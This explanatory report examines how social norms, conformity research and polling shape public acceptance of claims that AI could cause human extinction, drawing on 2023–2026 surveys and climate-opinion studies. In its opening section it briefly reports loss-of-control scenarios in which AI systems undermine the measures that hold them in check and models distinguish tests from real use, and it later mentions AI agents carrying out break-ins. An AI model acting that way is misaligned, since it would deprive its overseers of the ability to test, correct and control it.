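# Social norms and the public acceptance of catastrophic AI risk claims

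## What it means to accept a claim about AI catastrophe

The catastrophic AI risk claim is that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or a comparable, irreversible disaster. Some AI researchers, company executives and campaigners make this claim publicly, while others with the same training reject it. People outside the field hear both views and have to decide how to interpret the disagreement. Besides the arguments, they draw on their beliefs about what other people think, their expectations of how others would judge them for accepting the claim, and their sense of who they are. Social psychologists have studied such influences for decades, mostly in experiments unrelated to AI.

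### The claim, and why few people can check it

The bluntest claims of AI catastrophe concern human extinction. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of this outcome, argued that AI far smarter than all humans "would go catastrophically wrong" if people built it with today's methods and understanding.

Loss of control is broader. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both cases where people passively cede control and cases where AI systems actively undermine the measures that hold them in check. Neither kind of case has to end in extinction. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026),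 a permanent loss of control could instead leave humanity alive but marginal. That outcome still falls under the claim, because nobody could undo it.

A person could cause a catastrophe with a weapon that AI helped to make, even if the AI never acted outside human control. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Scams and faked images are also misuse, but they fall far short of catastrophe. Someone who finds catastrophe through misuse plausible may still find the claim about extinction absurd.

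Members of the public cannot investigate claims about AI catastrophe in their spare time. There is no past AI catastrophe to study, and *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts arguments from several sides, includes the complaint that this absence breeds complacency. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that for risks that future systems may pose, the evidence consists of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. They add that developers have reasons to withhold important information, and that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Even experts with a laboratory therefore have incomplete evidence. The Singapore Consensus describes systems that undermine human control in certain scenarios, but treats this as evidence about component abilities rather than proof that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

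That leaves trusting experts, who disagree with each other. Scher told TVW that AI researchers in one survey put the chance that the technology "kills us all" at a median of something like 10%. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has argued that the takeover risk is overblown, and he fears centralised control of AI more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three areas of AI risk that concerned them most over five years. Only 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice. A layperson who decides to follow the experts still has to choose which ones, with little to go on except reputation, manner and what everyone else seems to think.

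### Five kinds of acceptance

Ruth, an invented example, keeps the books for a plumbing firm. A pollster calls and asks how likely it is that AI will one day destroy humanity. She says "somewhat likely" and means it, but she doesn't worry much about it. When the pollster asks what the government should deal with first, she names hospital waiting lists and prices. She has never brought up the risk from AI with her husband or at lunch, and the next morning she has a chatbot draft a letter about a late invoice.

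Accepting a claim about AI catastrophe can mean agreeing with it in a poll, worrying about it, ranking it as a priority, voicing it to others, or acting on it. People can do some of these without the others. One person may agree with the claim and do nothing more. Another may dread a catastrophe he would call unlikely if asked, and a father may join a march because his daughter wanted company.

Researchers know far more about whether people agree with claims about AI than about how people feel or act in response. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that what people think about AI differs from what they feel, and that neither translates directly into what they do. They drew on a database of 189 public opinion studies, ending in 2023, in which 88% of the survey questions measured beliefs and evaluations, 7% behaviour and 4% emotion.

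Surveys that ask about both agreement and priority show that people can accept a claim about AI risk without ranking it highly. In early 2023, 28% of American and 20% of British respondents told one polling firm that there was a real risk of AI causing a breakdown of civilisation within fifty years. Dreksler and colleagues note that this was the lowest share for any risk on the list, which also included nuclear war and a pandemic, but caution that such comparisons are few and dated. Experts show a similar gap. In the study of 272 experts, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among top concerns and twentieth by severity, though the experts rated severity only in their own fields. A survey's wording can also make it hard to separate agreement from priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from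 AI "should be a global priority", a phrase from a statement that hundreds of researchers and executives signed in 2023. Ruth could agree with that and still consider her hospital a higher priority.

Action is the most demanding of the five. About two-thirds of Americans in a September 2026 poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) contrasts such majorities with a February 2026 march in London, which drew around three hundred people and which its organisers called the largest protest yet about AI safety. The contrast is striking but loose, because it compares Americans with Londoners in different months, and most people never march about anything.

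### What others do and what others approve of

*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes two kinds of belief about other people that are both called "norms". A descriptive norm is what a person thinks most others believe or do. The paper covers only what people do, but for a claim about the future, what they believe matters as much. An injunctive norm is what a person thinks others approve or disapprove of. The two are easy to confuse because people mostly do what they approve of.

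Injunctive and descriptive norms can also conflict. In Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors were carrying off the fossil wood, Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, laid out marked pieces along three paths over five weekends and rotated four signs at the entrances. When the sign appealed to the injunctive norm with "Please don't remove the petrified wood from the park," visitors took 1.67% of the pieces. They took 7.92% when the sign read "Many past visitors have removed the petrified wood from the park," which also condemned theft but told visitors that it was common.

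The percentages represent about 19 pieces out of 240 and 5 out of 300, and one visitor could have taken several. The researchers also had no unsigned path for comparison, so the results don't show how much the second sign raised theft above its usual level.

Ruth may suspect that most of her colleagues think AI could end badly, which is a descriptive norm in favour of agreeing. She may also be sure that all of them would roll their eyes if she brought it up at lunch, which is an injunctive norm against speaking. A single message can also convey conflicting norms. The full headline of the SmarterArticles post combines a claim that most Americans fear extinction with a question about why nobody has acted, so it makes both worry and inaction look common. Readers may respond as the park's visitors did, but that is a guess until someone tests it with messages about AI.

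A norm also has to be on a person's mind to influence them. In a study published in 1990, Cialdini and colleagues put handbills under the windscreen wipers of 139 visitors to a hospital car park and watched who dropped them on the ground. In a littered car park 41% did, compared with 11% in a clean one. The gap was wider when drivers had just seen a passer-by, who was working for the researchers, throw down a handbill. In that case 54% littered in the littered car park and 6% in the clean one, compared with 32% and 14% when the passer-by simply walked on. The fall from 14% to 6% was too small to be reliable on its own. Seeing someone litter drew drivers' attention to the state of the floor, which then had more influence on what they did. According to FORRT's open textbook *Social Norms*, a later replication also found that the state of the surroundings influenced littering, but even one piece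 of litter could encourage more, where the original theory predicted less. If the main 1990 result carries over to beliefs about AI, what others think should influence people most when something has just reminded them of it.

### Others as evidence and others as judges

Knowing what other people think can change a person's answer because those people might be right, or because disagreeing with them is unpleasant. In 1955, Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* named these effects informational and normative influence. Informational influence is the influence to accept what one learns from others as evidence about reality. Normative influence is the influence to conform to others' expectations, which brings warmth when one meets them and alienation when one does not. Either can occur without the other, since a person may believe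 an opponent without wanting to please him or repeat a friend's opinion without believing it.

In the experiment, 101 psychology students in New York judged which of three lines matched a given line, a task with an obvious answer. Each student completed two series of 18 judgments. On 12 judgments in each series, everyone else gave the same wrong answer, so each student had 24 chances to repeat the others' error.

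Students who sat face to face with the others, who were actors, made 7.08 such errors on average, while those who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons made 5.92. In earlier research, people who judged such lines alone had averaged well under one. Most of the effect therefore remained when the others could not show disapproval, and Deutsch and Gerard concluded that the students were treating the others' answers as information. Some fear of disapproval probably remained too, since many students had not grasped that their answers were anonymous.

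In another version, the students stayed behind the partitions but formed a team, and the five most accurate of twenty teams would win theatre tickets. Belonging to a team doubled the errors, to 12.47, even though the groups were small and had existed for only minutes. Each student could have helped the team most by trusting their own eyes, but seven of the fifteen mentioned a sense of obligation to the others.

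The students judging line lengths could see the lines, whereas people judging claims about AI catastrophe have nothing comparable to look at. Leon Festinger, another social psychologist, had argued that when people cannot check a belief against physical reality, they rely on "social reality", the beliefs of others. That seems to describe the AI case. Deutsch and Gerard qualified this by suggesting, without data, that someone who thinks everybody else finds a question just as hard has no reason to trust their judgment over her own, unless she takes agreement among several unsure people as better evidence than one unsure opinion. They also suggested that her own doubt makes her more open to pressure. If they were right, and if the point carries over to AI, Ruth can learn little about extinction from her colleagues, but fear of embarrassment could easily stop her from mentioning it to them.

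Descriptive norms often go with informational influence and injunctive norms with normative influence, but a descriptive norm can have either kind of influence. When Ruth learns that half the office worries about AI, she may conclude that the worry is reasonable, which is informational influence, or only that nobody will laugh at her any more, which is normative influence.

### Telling the influences apart

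How Ruth sees herself and how she sees the worry also influence her. Self-identity is the kind of person someone thinks they are, so far as this guides what they believe and do. Ruth thinks of herself as level-headed, and she believes level-headed people do not predict the end of the world.

Perceived normality is the sense that a belief or worry is ordinary for a sensible person to have. Someone could know that millions of people share a worry and still find it odd to feel in everyday life.

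In daily life these influences usually occur together, so researchers can't tell from a survey which one is at work. An experimenter would have to change one and hold the others constant. To detect informational influence, the experimenter could tell Ruth privately what well-informed people believe, then ask for her view again later, also in private. If her answer has changed and stays changed, she has taken their view as evidence. *Influencing and Conforming*, a textbook chapter, describes such private acceptance as the normal result of informational influence. To detect normative influence, the experimenter could change who sees her answer. If Ruth agrees on an anonymous form but shrugs in front of her colleagues, she is responding to whether they approve.

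The effect of self-identity should be visible when neither the audience nor the number of believers makes a difference. Deutsch and Gerard came close to testing this. Before some students saw the others' answers, they wrote down their own on a pad that they then wiped clean, so that no one else would know it. Errors in the anonymous condition fell from 5.92 to 3.90. The students were at least partly trying to stay consistent with themselves, though writing an answer down also makes it harder to misremember. An equivalent test for Ruth would keep the claim, the audience and the number of believers the same and change only the sort of person who seems to hold the claim, from a prophet of doom to a careful bookkeeper.

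Perceived normality is the hardest to isolate because Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren include it in their definition of a descriptive norm as what is "typical or normal". An experimenter could let Ruth overhear a colleague mention the worry in a flat voice, between two remarks about parking, and then ask her how many people she thinks share it and what they would think of her for expressing it. If her estimates have not changed but she finds the worry easier to take seriously, perceived normality has an effect of its own. If she also thinks more people share it, the experimenter may only have changed a descriptive norm.

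## What polls show, and what a poll answer means

Most of what researchers know about public acceptance of claims about AI catastrophe comes from polls like the one that reached Ruth. In September and October 2026, American pollsters published totals on the subject that ranged from 33% to 73%. The gap comes from differences in what the pollsters asked and counted, not from a sudden change in public opinion.

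### Movement since 2023

To measure a change in opinion, pollsters have to repeat a question word for word, and few have done this with AI. Our World in Data, which publishes long-run statistics, notes that most surveys on the subject capture only a single moment.

The polling firm YouGov is an exception. In April, YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) found that 19% of 20,810 American adults were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". When YouGov repeated the question in November, the total had fallen from 46% to 43%. About a year later it was 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. Longterm Wiki, a secondary compilation, gives 37% for March 2025 and 43% for June, and YouGov (2025) also describes a rise between those months. Concern therefore fell for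 more than a year and a half, while millions of people were getting used to chatbots, and then returned to its late 2023 level.

The research company Ipsos has asked looser questions, and the answers have barely changed. In May 2023, 61% of Americans believed that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Government Technology's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?* reported that in August 2025, 58% feared that AI "could risk the future of humankind" and 20% disagreed. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reported a figure of 62% among registered voters in early October 2026, roughly the same share of voters as in August 2025. During those fourteen months, AI agents carried out several break-ins and the heads of AI companies issued public warnings. Perhaps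 the news changed few minds. It may also have strengthened the views of people who already agreed, which the percentage who agree would not show.

Comparing polls that asked different questions can make concern appear to have surged. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. That total of 73% is well above YouGov's 46% from 2023, but Quinnipiac asked about a weaker claim. A system can threaten human survival without ending it, and "could potentially" commits a respondent to less than "will". Some of the difference may still reflect a real rise in concern, since the YouGov readings predate the events of 2026.

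Other pollsters asked about likelihood or degrees of risk. The September 2026 poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity used a graded scale. The Express Tribune reports that 17% chose "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate". In October, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of registered voters called extinction through AI likely in summer 2026. The low end of the range is from April 2023, when Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that only 22% of American adults thought extinction through AI at least moderately likely within fifty years.

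| Pollster and dates | Question | Sample and mode | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April 2023 | Concern "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 20,810 adults, online | 19% very, 27% somewhat concerned |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Likelihood that AI causes human extinction in the next 50 years | 2,444 adults, online | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Worry in daily life about the negative effects of AI | Same poll | 72% little or not at all |
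| YouGov, 20 November 2023 | Same as April 2023 | 1,989 adults, online | 18% very, 25% somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, 27 November to 3 December 2024, via MarketingProfs | Same as April 2023 | 1,110 adults, online | 36% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, June 2025, via Longterm Wiki | Same as April 2023 | Adults, online | 16% very, 27% somewhat concerned |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 13–18 August 2025, via Government Technology | "AI could risk the future of humankind" | 4,446 adults, probability panel | 58% yes, 20% no |
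| The Argument, 29 May to 3 June 2026, via Jain | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 3,008 registered voters | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September 2026, via The Express Tribune | Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 2,064 adults, online | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 24–27 September 2026 | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 1,202 adults, probably by interview | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |
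| Reuters/Ipsos, six days to 5 October 2026, via Reuters | Whether AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | Registered voters | 62% yes |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October 2026, via The Pulse of NH | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 2,545 adults, probability panel | 33% high risk |

The samples differ too. In a probability panel, people are invited to join at random. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) describes such a panel and gives a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points. Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up for studies, and adjusted the results statistically to match the adult population. People who volunteer for online studies may know more about AI than other adults, and weighting by age or education would not fully correct for that.

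The sample size and dates for Quinnipiac's poll come from *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*, a report on the partisan site Al-Ahed News. Quinnipiac itself lists some answers as volunteered, which suggests that an interviewer asked the questions. Some people may answer differently when another person is listening than they would on a web form.

### "Concerned", "likely" and "risk"

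In 2023, Rethink Priorities objected that YouGov's question about how "concerned" people were was ambiguous. A respondent could take "concerned" to mean how probable extinction is, how bad it would be, how anxious she feels, or some mix of these. Ruth, for example, said "somewhat likely" when the pollster asked her about the end of humanity. If he had asked how concerned she was, she might have said "very", because it would be dreadful, or "not very", because she seldom thinks about it.

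Rethink Priorities therefore asked about worry and likelihood separately. In the same month that 46% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about the end of the human race, 72% told Rethink Priorities they worried little or not at all in daily life about the negative effects of AI. Fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. The question covered every kind of negative effect, including lost jobs, so daily worry about extinction alone was presumably rarer still. However, Rethink Priorities did not ask how much people worried about anything else, and many people who fear nuclear war would also say they give it little thought on an ordinary day.

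How likely an event is depends on the period in question. When YouGov asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without setting a time limit, 17% said very likely and 27% said somewhat likely, a total of 44%. Someone who expected extinction in a thousand years could honestly have given either answer. Rethink Priorities set time limits and found that 22% thought extinction was at least moderately likely within fifty years, and 9% within ten years. The time limits may not explain the whole drop from 44%, because Rethink Priorities also offered the answer "slightly likely", which some of those who told YouGov "somewhat likely" might have preferred.

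The word "could" makes a statement even easier to agree with. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports a YouGov poll from August 2023 in which about three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans believed that AI could someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race. A person who puts the chance at one in a thousand can agree with that. Adding a condition has a similar effect. In Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), commissioned by a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, half of 2,000 American adults thought significant harm to humanity very likely "without proper safeguards". Someone who expects good safeguards could give the same answer without being worried.

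"Risk" is vaguer than "likely", because people weigh how bad an outcome would be as well as how probable it is. Still, the shares giving the strongest answers in autumn 2026 are close. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% were very concerned. In Public First's, 37% chose "almost certain" or "significant", and in the October poll, 33% saw a high risk. Weaker answers add roughly another quarter or third of the public. These totals are consistent with about a third of Americans holding the catastrophic AI risk claim firmly and about as many again holding it loosely. But each pollster questioned different people, so we can't tell from the totals whether the "very concerned" third would also be the "high risk" third.

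The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults, completed on 20 September 2026, in which 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Quinnipiac's figure is also 73%, but the two results are unrelated. Serious harm to society includes mass unemployment, so a respondent who thought extinction absurd could easily share the worry.

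Respondents also have to decide what "AI" means. In January 2023, Monmouth University described it as computers that can think for themselves, and 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Rethink Priorities suggests that Monmouth's description may have made people think of hostile machines. But Rethink Priorities had also offered more answer options, and it could not say for certain what caused the gap.

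Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* looked at this more directly. In October 2025, 500 American adults said whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, and an automated interviewer then asked what they had been picturing. Most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT and their own use of them. Of the people who mentioned only effects on individuals, 62% saw more benefits, compared with 31% of those who brought up effects on society. Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers. That is too strong, because the interviewer asked for reasons afterwards, and someone who dislikes AI may cite job losses to explain an answer already given. Still, people who picture a letter-writing tool are hardly answering the same question as people who picture an autonomous weapon.

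Another YouGov result shows how loosely these answers track probability. In *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, about the same as the 43% for AI in June 2025. Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses are technologies too, so if people were reporting probabilities, more of them should have been concerned about technology in general than about AI. Perhaps people hear "a technology" and think of AI. They may also respond to how vivid a threat is, and "AI" is more vivid than "a technology".

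### Who names AI without a prompt

Asking people whether AI might end humanity suggests the idea to them. To find out who thinks of it unprompted, researchers ask people to name possible causes of human extinction in their own words. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such risks, asked Americans and Dutch people for the three most likely causes by 2100. About 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch included AI.

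Longterm Wiki reports a rise in the American figure, from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023, and links it to news coverage of ChatGPT. The second survey had only 300 respondents, so 12.3% represents about 37 people, with a margin of error of nearly four percentage points. A rise is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

A larger study followed in Britain between 31 July and 2 August 2024, when Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults to type in the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a hundred years. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked the sorting by hand. After weighting, 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% pandemics. The figure for AI was 9%, compared with 10% for natural disasters and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events.

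In a 2023 YouGov poll that let people pick up to three causes from a list, about 17% picked AI or robots. Climate change got 38% on the list, compared with 58% in the open question. Rethink Priorities suspects that this is partly because most people given a list seem to have picked two items, whereas most people in its own study named three. Fewer picks should have lowered AI's share too, but it was nearly twice as high on the list as in the open question.

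Rethink Priorities offers two explanations, which it calls speculative. Perhaps extinction through AI doesn't occur to most people but seems plausible once somebody mentions it. Or perhaps it does occur to them, but they leave it out because it might look silly, until they see it on a list and conclude that it is an acceptable answer. People in the British study typed their answers into a web form without an interviewer, which makes embarrassment a little less likely as the main cause, though people can feel foolish even when filling in a form. An experimenter could test the two explanations by showing everyone a neutral news item that mentions AI, such as one about chips, before asking the open question. If AI simply hadn't occurred to people, more of them should then name it.

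The British answers date from 2024, before AI agents broke into companies and executives talked of slowing down. More people would probably name AI unprompted now. Another prompted poll couldn't show whether they would, because a large majority already agrees when prompted.

### Whether people agree with anything

Some respondents agree with almost any statement a pollster reads out. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, and it is an obvious objection to a poll in which 60% of people agree that AI could end humanity. A respondent who knows little about AI and wants to finish the survey may find it easiest to say yes.

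One way to check for habitual agreement is to offer statements that point in opposite directions. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) did this in an online survey of 2,519 Americans in October 2025, which asked about the use of AI in science and technology. It found that 45.4% agreed that this use would make life better for the average person, and 34.9% agreed that it would make life worse. More people expected harmful unintended outcomes (69.5%) than valuable ones (51.7%). These two figures total 121%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. They may have meant both answers, since AI could have both kinds of outcome, but some may have agreed out of habit. Habit alone can't explain the results, though, because it would have produced about the same rate of agreement with all four statements.

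Pollsters can also make people choose, so that respondents can't simply agree with every policy. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 1,007 likely voters picked between pairs of policies. Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation with 78%, and a ban on more powerful AI beat it with 63%. When the choice was between standards and the ban, 66% chose standards. Voters seem to have had real preferences, and they preferred the moderate policy to either extreme. But the AI Policy Institute campaigns for stricter rules and chose the pairs itself. An opponent of such rules would probably have included a drawback, such as slower medical research.

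In these polls, most respondents supported a pause on some AI research, but the size of the majority varied with the wording and sample. YouGov tested three versions of the question in 2023 and found between 58% and 61% in favour. One version mentioned that more than a thousand technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause. Rethink Priorities instead said that "some" leaders had signed and that others disagreed, and found 51% in favour and 25% opposed. Respondents may have treated the number of signatories as a descriptive norm, meaning a sign of what well-informed people believed. But Rethink Priorities changed several things at once and used a different sample, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from removing that number.

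Most of this evidence concerns policy or the effects of AI in general. For catastrophe itself, the best reply to the objection comes from the graded questions of autumn 2026, which people could not answer by simply agreeing. Quinnipiac offered two unconcerned answers, and only 25% of people chose either one. Public First offered a range of risk levels, and 63% chose "moderate" or higher. Majorities therefore accept, under several different wordings, that AI could threaten humanity, but only 27% called extinction likely in June 2026. A more direct test would ask half of a sample whether they agree that AI could end humanity, and the other half whether they agree that it never could. If 60% agreed in each half, the objectors would be right.

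A respondent might also invent an opinion on the spot, which survey researchers call a pseudo-opinion. If many people did this, their answers should change when they are asked again months later. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, reports on 1,241 Americans interviewed in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Both times, they were asked whether AI's impact on the United States would be positive or negative over the next ten years, and the correlation between their two answers was 0.64. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same place relative to the others, and 0 would mean that the first answer did not help predict the second. The correlation for how often people had used AI in the past month was 0.66. People were nearly as consistent in predicting AI's effect on the country as in reporting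 their own recent use of it, although their use may really have changed between interviews.

That consistency is good evidence that people weren't making up their answers on the spot, at least about AI's general effects. Answers about extinction could be less stable because the subject is less familiar. Consistency also doesn't rule out acquiescence, since a person who says yes to everything in one survey will probably do so again in the next.

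### Agreement, ranking and action

In the poll that Jain describes, 27% of registered voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters listed AI among their two most important issues. The poll found that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but left AI off that list, so about 2% thought it likely and included AI. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. Rounding makes these fractions imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to have done very little to make AI a political priority.

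Some of these voters may have been consistent. The question about extinction set no date, and someone who expects it in three centuries has reason to care more about rent. Respondents could also choose only two issues, so some may have left out others that worried them. Jain prefers the explanation that the danger remains theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives, after which opinion could change fast. He compares it to abortion in the United States, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* gave little sign of how badly the ruling would hurt Republicans. The comparison is only suggestive, because no one could observe voters' reaction after an extinction.

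AI ranked even lower in an open question about priorities. Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026), conducted by RMG Research in June, asked people to name the most important political issue in a few words. The economy came first with 34%. AI had no category of its own, although climate change had one with 1%. Either very few people mentioned AI, or the coders filed it under something else, such as the economy for those who feared for their jobs. In the AI Policy Institute's poll from the same month, though, 74% of voters thought that AI would become a more important political issue.

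People also rank catastrophe low among the risks of AI. In the October 2026 poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it. Extinction was lowest on the list, at 33%. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose between kinds of harm to humanity, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Misuse can also be catastrophic, so the 52% haven't necessarily rejected the claim that AI poses a catastrophic risk. They may just find it easier to imagine a person using AI maliciously than an AI being malicious itself.

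AI also ranks low when people are asked about possible causes of extinction. YouGov found in April 2023 that at least four other causes concerned more Americans. When Rethink Priorities asked people to choose just one cause, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. These rankings are more than three years old, and the gap may have narrowed since.

Worry about AI seems to depend more on ordinary harms than on extinction. In the same 2023 poll, expecting AI to do more harm than good was more closely associated with daily worry than expecting it to cause extinction. Rethink Priorities suggests that losing a job is easier to picture than the end of humanity, and that people may think more about problems they feel able to do something about. It also acknowledges that a question about overall harm captures more kinds of fear, which alone could produce this pattern.

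Polls are least informative about whether people act on their views. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of Americans said slowing AI development would be a good thing, and 13% said it would be a bad thing. Quinnipiac gave people four options for what AI companies should do, and 47% chose slowing down, while 30% chose stopping until someone can evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports a preference for slowing development over stopping it. But people give up nothing by telling a pollster that companies should slow down, and they are still only expressing agreement, though with a policy rather than a prediction.

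Many people use AI often while expecting it to harm the country. In Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, 29% of people who used AI many times a month or almost every day expected its impact on the country to be negative, compared with 54% of those who had not used it in the past month. Some non-users may have avoided AI because they feared its effects, but it is at least as likely that people see less good in a tool they never use.

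Opposition to data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, is closer to action because residents can object to a particular building. Between Annenberg's two surveys, the share of Americans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The rise in opposition therefore probably didn't come from a more negative view of AI as a whole. Other possible reasons include noise and rising electricity bills, both of which Reuters mentions.

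## Mistaken beliefs about what other people think

Polls show that most Americans agree AI could threaten humanity, but they don't show whether people know that most others agree. Someone who believes that hardly anyone else agrees may think their own view is odd and keep it to themselves. If most people make this mistake, a majority could end up behaving like a small minority. Researchers have found similar mistakes about climate change, though correcting them has often changed people's own views and behaviour very little.

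### Pluralistic ignorance and false consensus

Ruth's guess about her neighbours is a second-order belief, a belief about what other people believe. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most members privately think. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, stress that the mistake has to be systematic and shared. Their example is college students, who overestimate how common and how welcome drinking is among their fellow students.

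When people misjudge public opinion but their errors don't lean the same way, they are ignorant of the polls but don't share a misperception. In *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*, Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues asked 2,801 Germans in September 2021 what percentage of their compatriots agreed that human activity was the primary cause of global warming. A typical guess was about 14 points off, but some people guessed too high and others too low, so the median guess was only about three points from the correct figure.

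Pluralistic ignorance differs from the false-consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's view. Researchers detect false consensus by comparing the guesses of people who hold a view with those of people who reject it, and pluralistic ignorance by comparing everyone's guesses with the true figure. Both errors appeared in a March 2015 survey that Mildenberger and Tingley (2017) report in *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs*. In that survey, 64% of Americans expected the United States to keep its side of a new climate accord with China. They guessed, on average, that 59% of Americans expected the same, while those who expected the country to fail guessed that only 40% expected it to comply. The 19-point gap between the groups is false consensus. Both groups also guessed below the true 64%, which is pluralistic ignorance. The average guess, weighted by group size, was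 about 52%, or 12 points too low.

Only 47% of Americans thought China would keep its side of an agreement. Those who did slightly overestimated how many others agreed with them, which is false consensus, and showed no sign of feeling outnumbered.

A majority can mistake itself for a minority only if its members underestimate how many people agree with them, but false consensus, the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's view, pushes their estimates up. On the question about American compliance, people in the majority underestimated its size by only five points and still knew they were in the majority. Most of the overall error came from people who disagreed with them. An average across the whole population can therefore make a majority seem much more mistaken about its size than it is.

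### Measuring the mistake

To measure mistaken beliefs about what other people think, researchers ask people for their own view and for an estimate of how many others share it, then compare the estimates with the actual share. *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) did this with 2,000 American adults in March 2021. Respondents said whether they tried to fight global warming and whether people in the United States should try. They then guessed how many out of 100 respondents had said yes to each question, and could earn a dollar for a guess within three of the truth. The average guess was that 51% tried, but 62% said they did, so respondents underestimated the descriptive norm by 11 points. They underestimated the injunctive norm by 18 points, with an average guess of 61% when 79% said people should try.

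Andre and colleagues asked people to guess what others had said, so that anyone who expected respondents to exaggerate their own virtue could allow for it. Otherwise, the low guesses might have been accurate, since fewer than 62% may really try to fight global warming. The researchers also checked the result with real money. Respondents in the first survey had divided $450 between themselves and a climate charity, and the researchers carried out the decisions of 25 participants picked at random. People gave away $225 on average. A later sample guessed $128, and 86% of its members guessed too low.

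The wording of the two questions also has to match. An earlier German poll found that 73% thought a tax on aviation fuel was a "rather good" idea, whereas 59.8% of the people Barnfield and colleagues surveyed agreed that the government should impose one. A researcher who asked people to guess the answers to one question and compared their guesses with answers to the other would find a gap of about 13 points even if every guess were accurate. Sparkman and colleagues took their figures for actual opinion from separate polls by Yale University, but they used the same policy descriptions and survey company, in the same year.

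Survey respondents who have no idea how many people hold a view tend to say 50%. Suppose 70% of a country holds some view, and half the respondents know this while the other half guess 50%. The average guess will be 60%, which is ten points too low, even though nobody thinks the view is unpopular. The same guessing would make people seem to overestimate support for a view held by 30%. Surveys will therefore tend to find that people underestimate majorities, partly because some respondents are guessing. Sparkman and colleagues found that their respondents' guesses did cluster around 50%, with another cluster around 25%.

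### How far off people are about climate change

The table compares actual opinion or behaviour with what people guessed. The German guesses are medians and the rest are averages.

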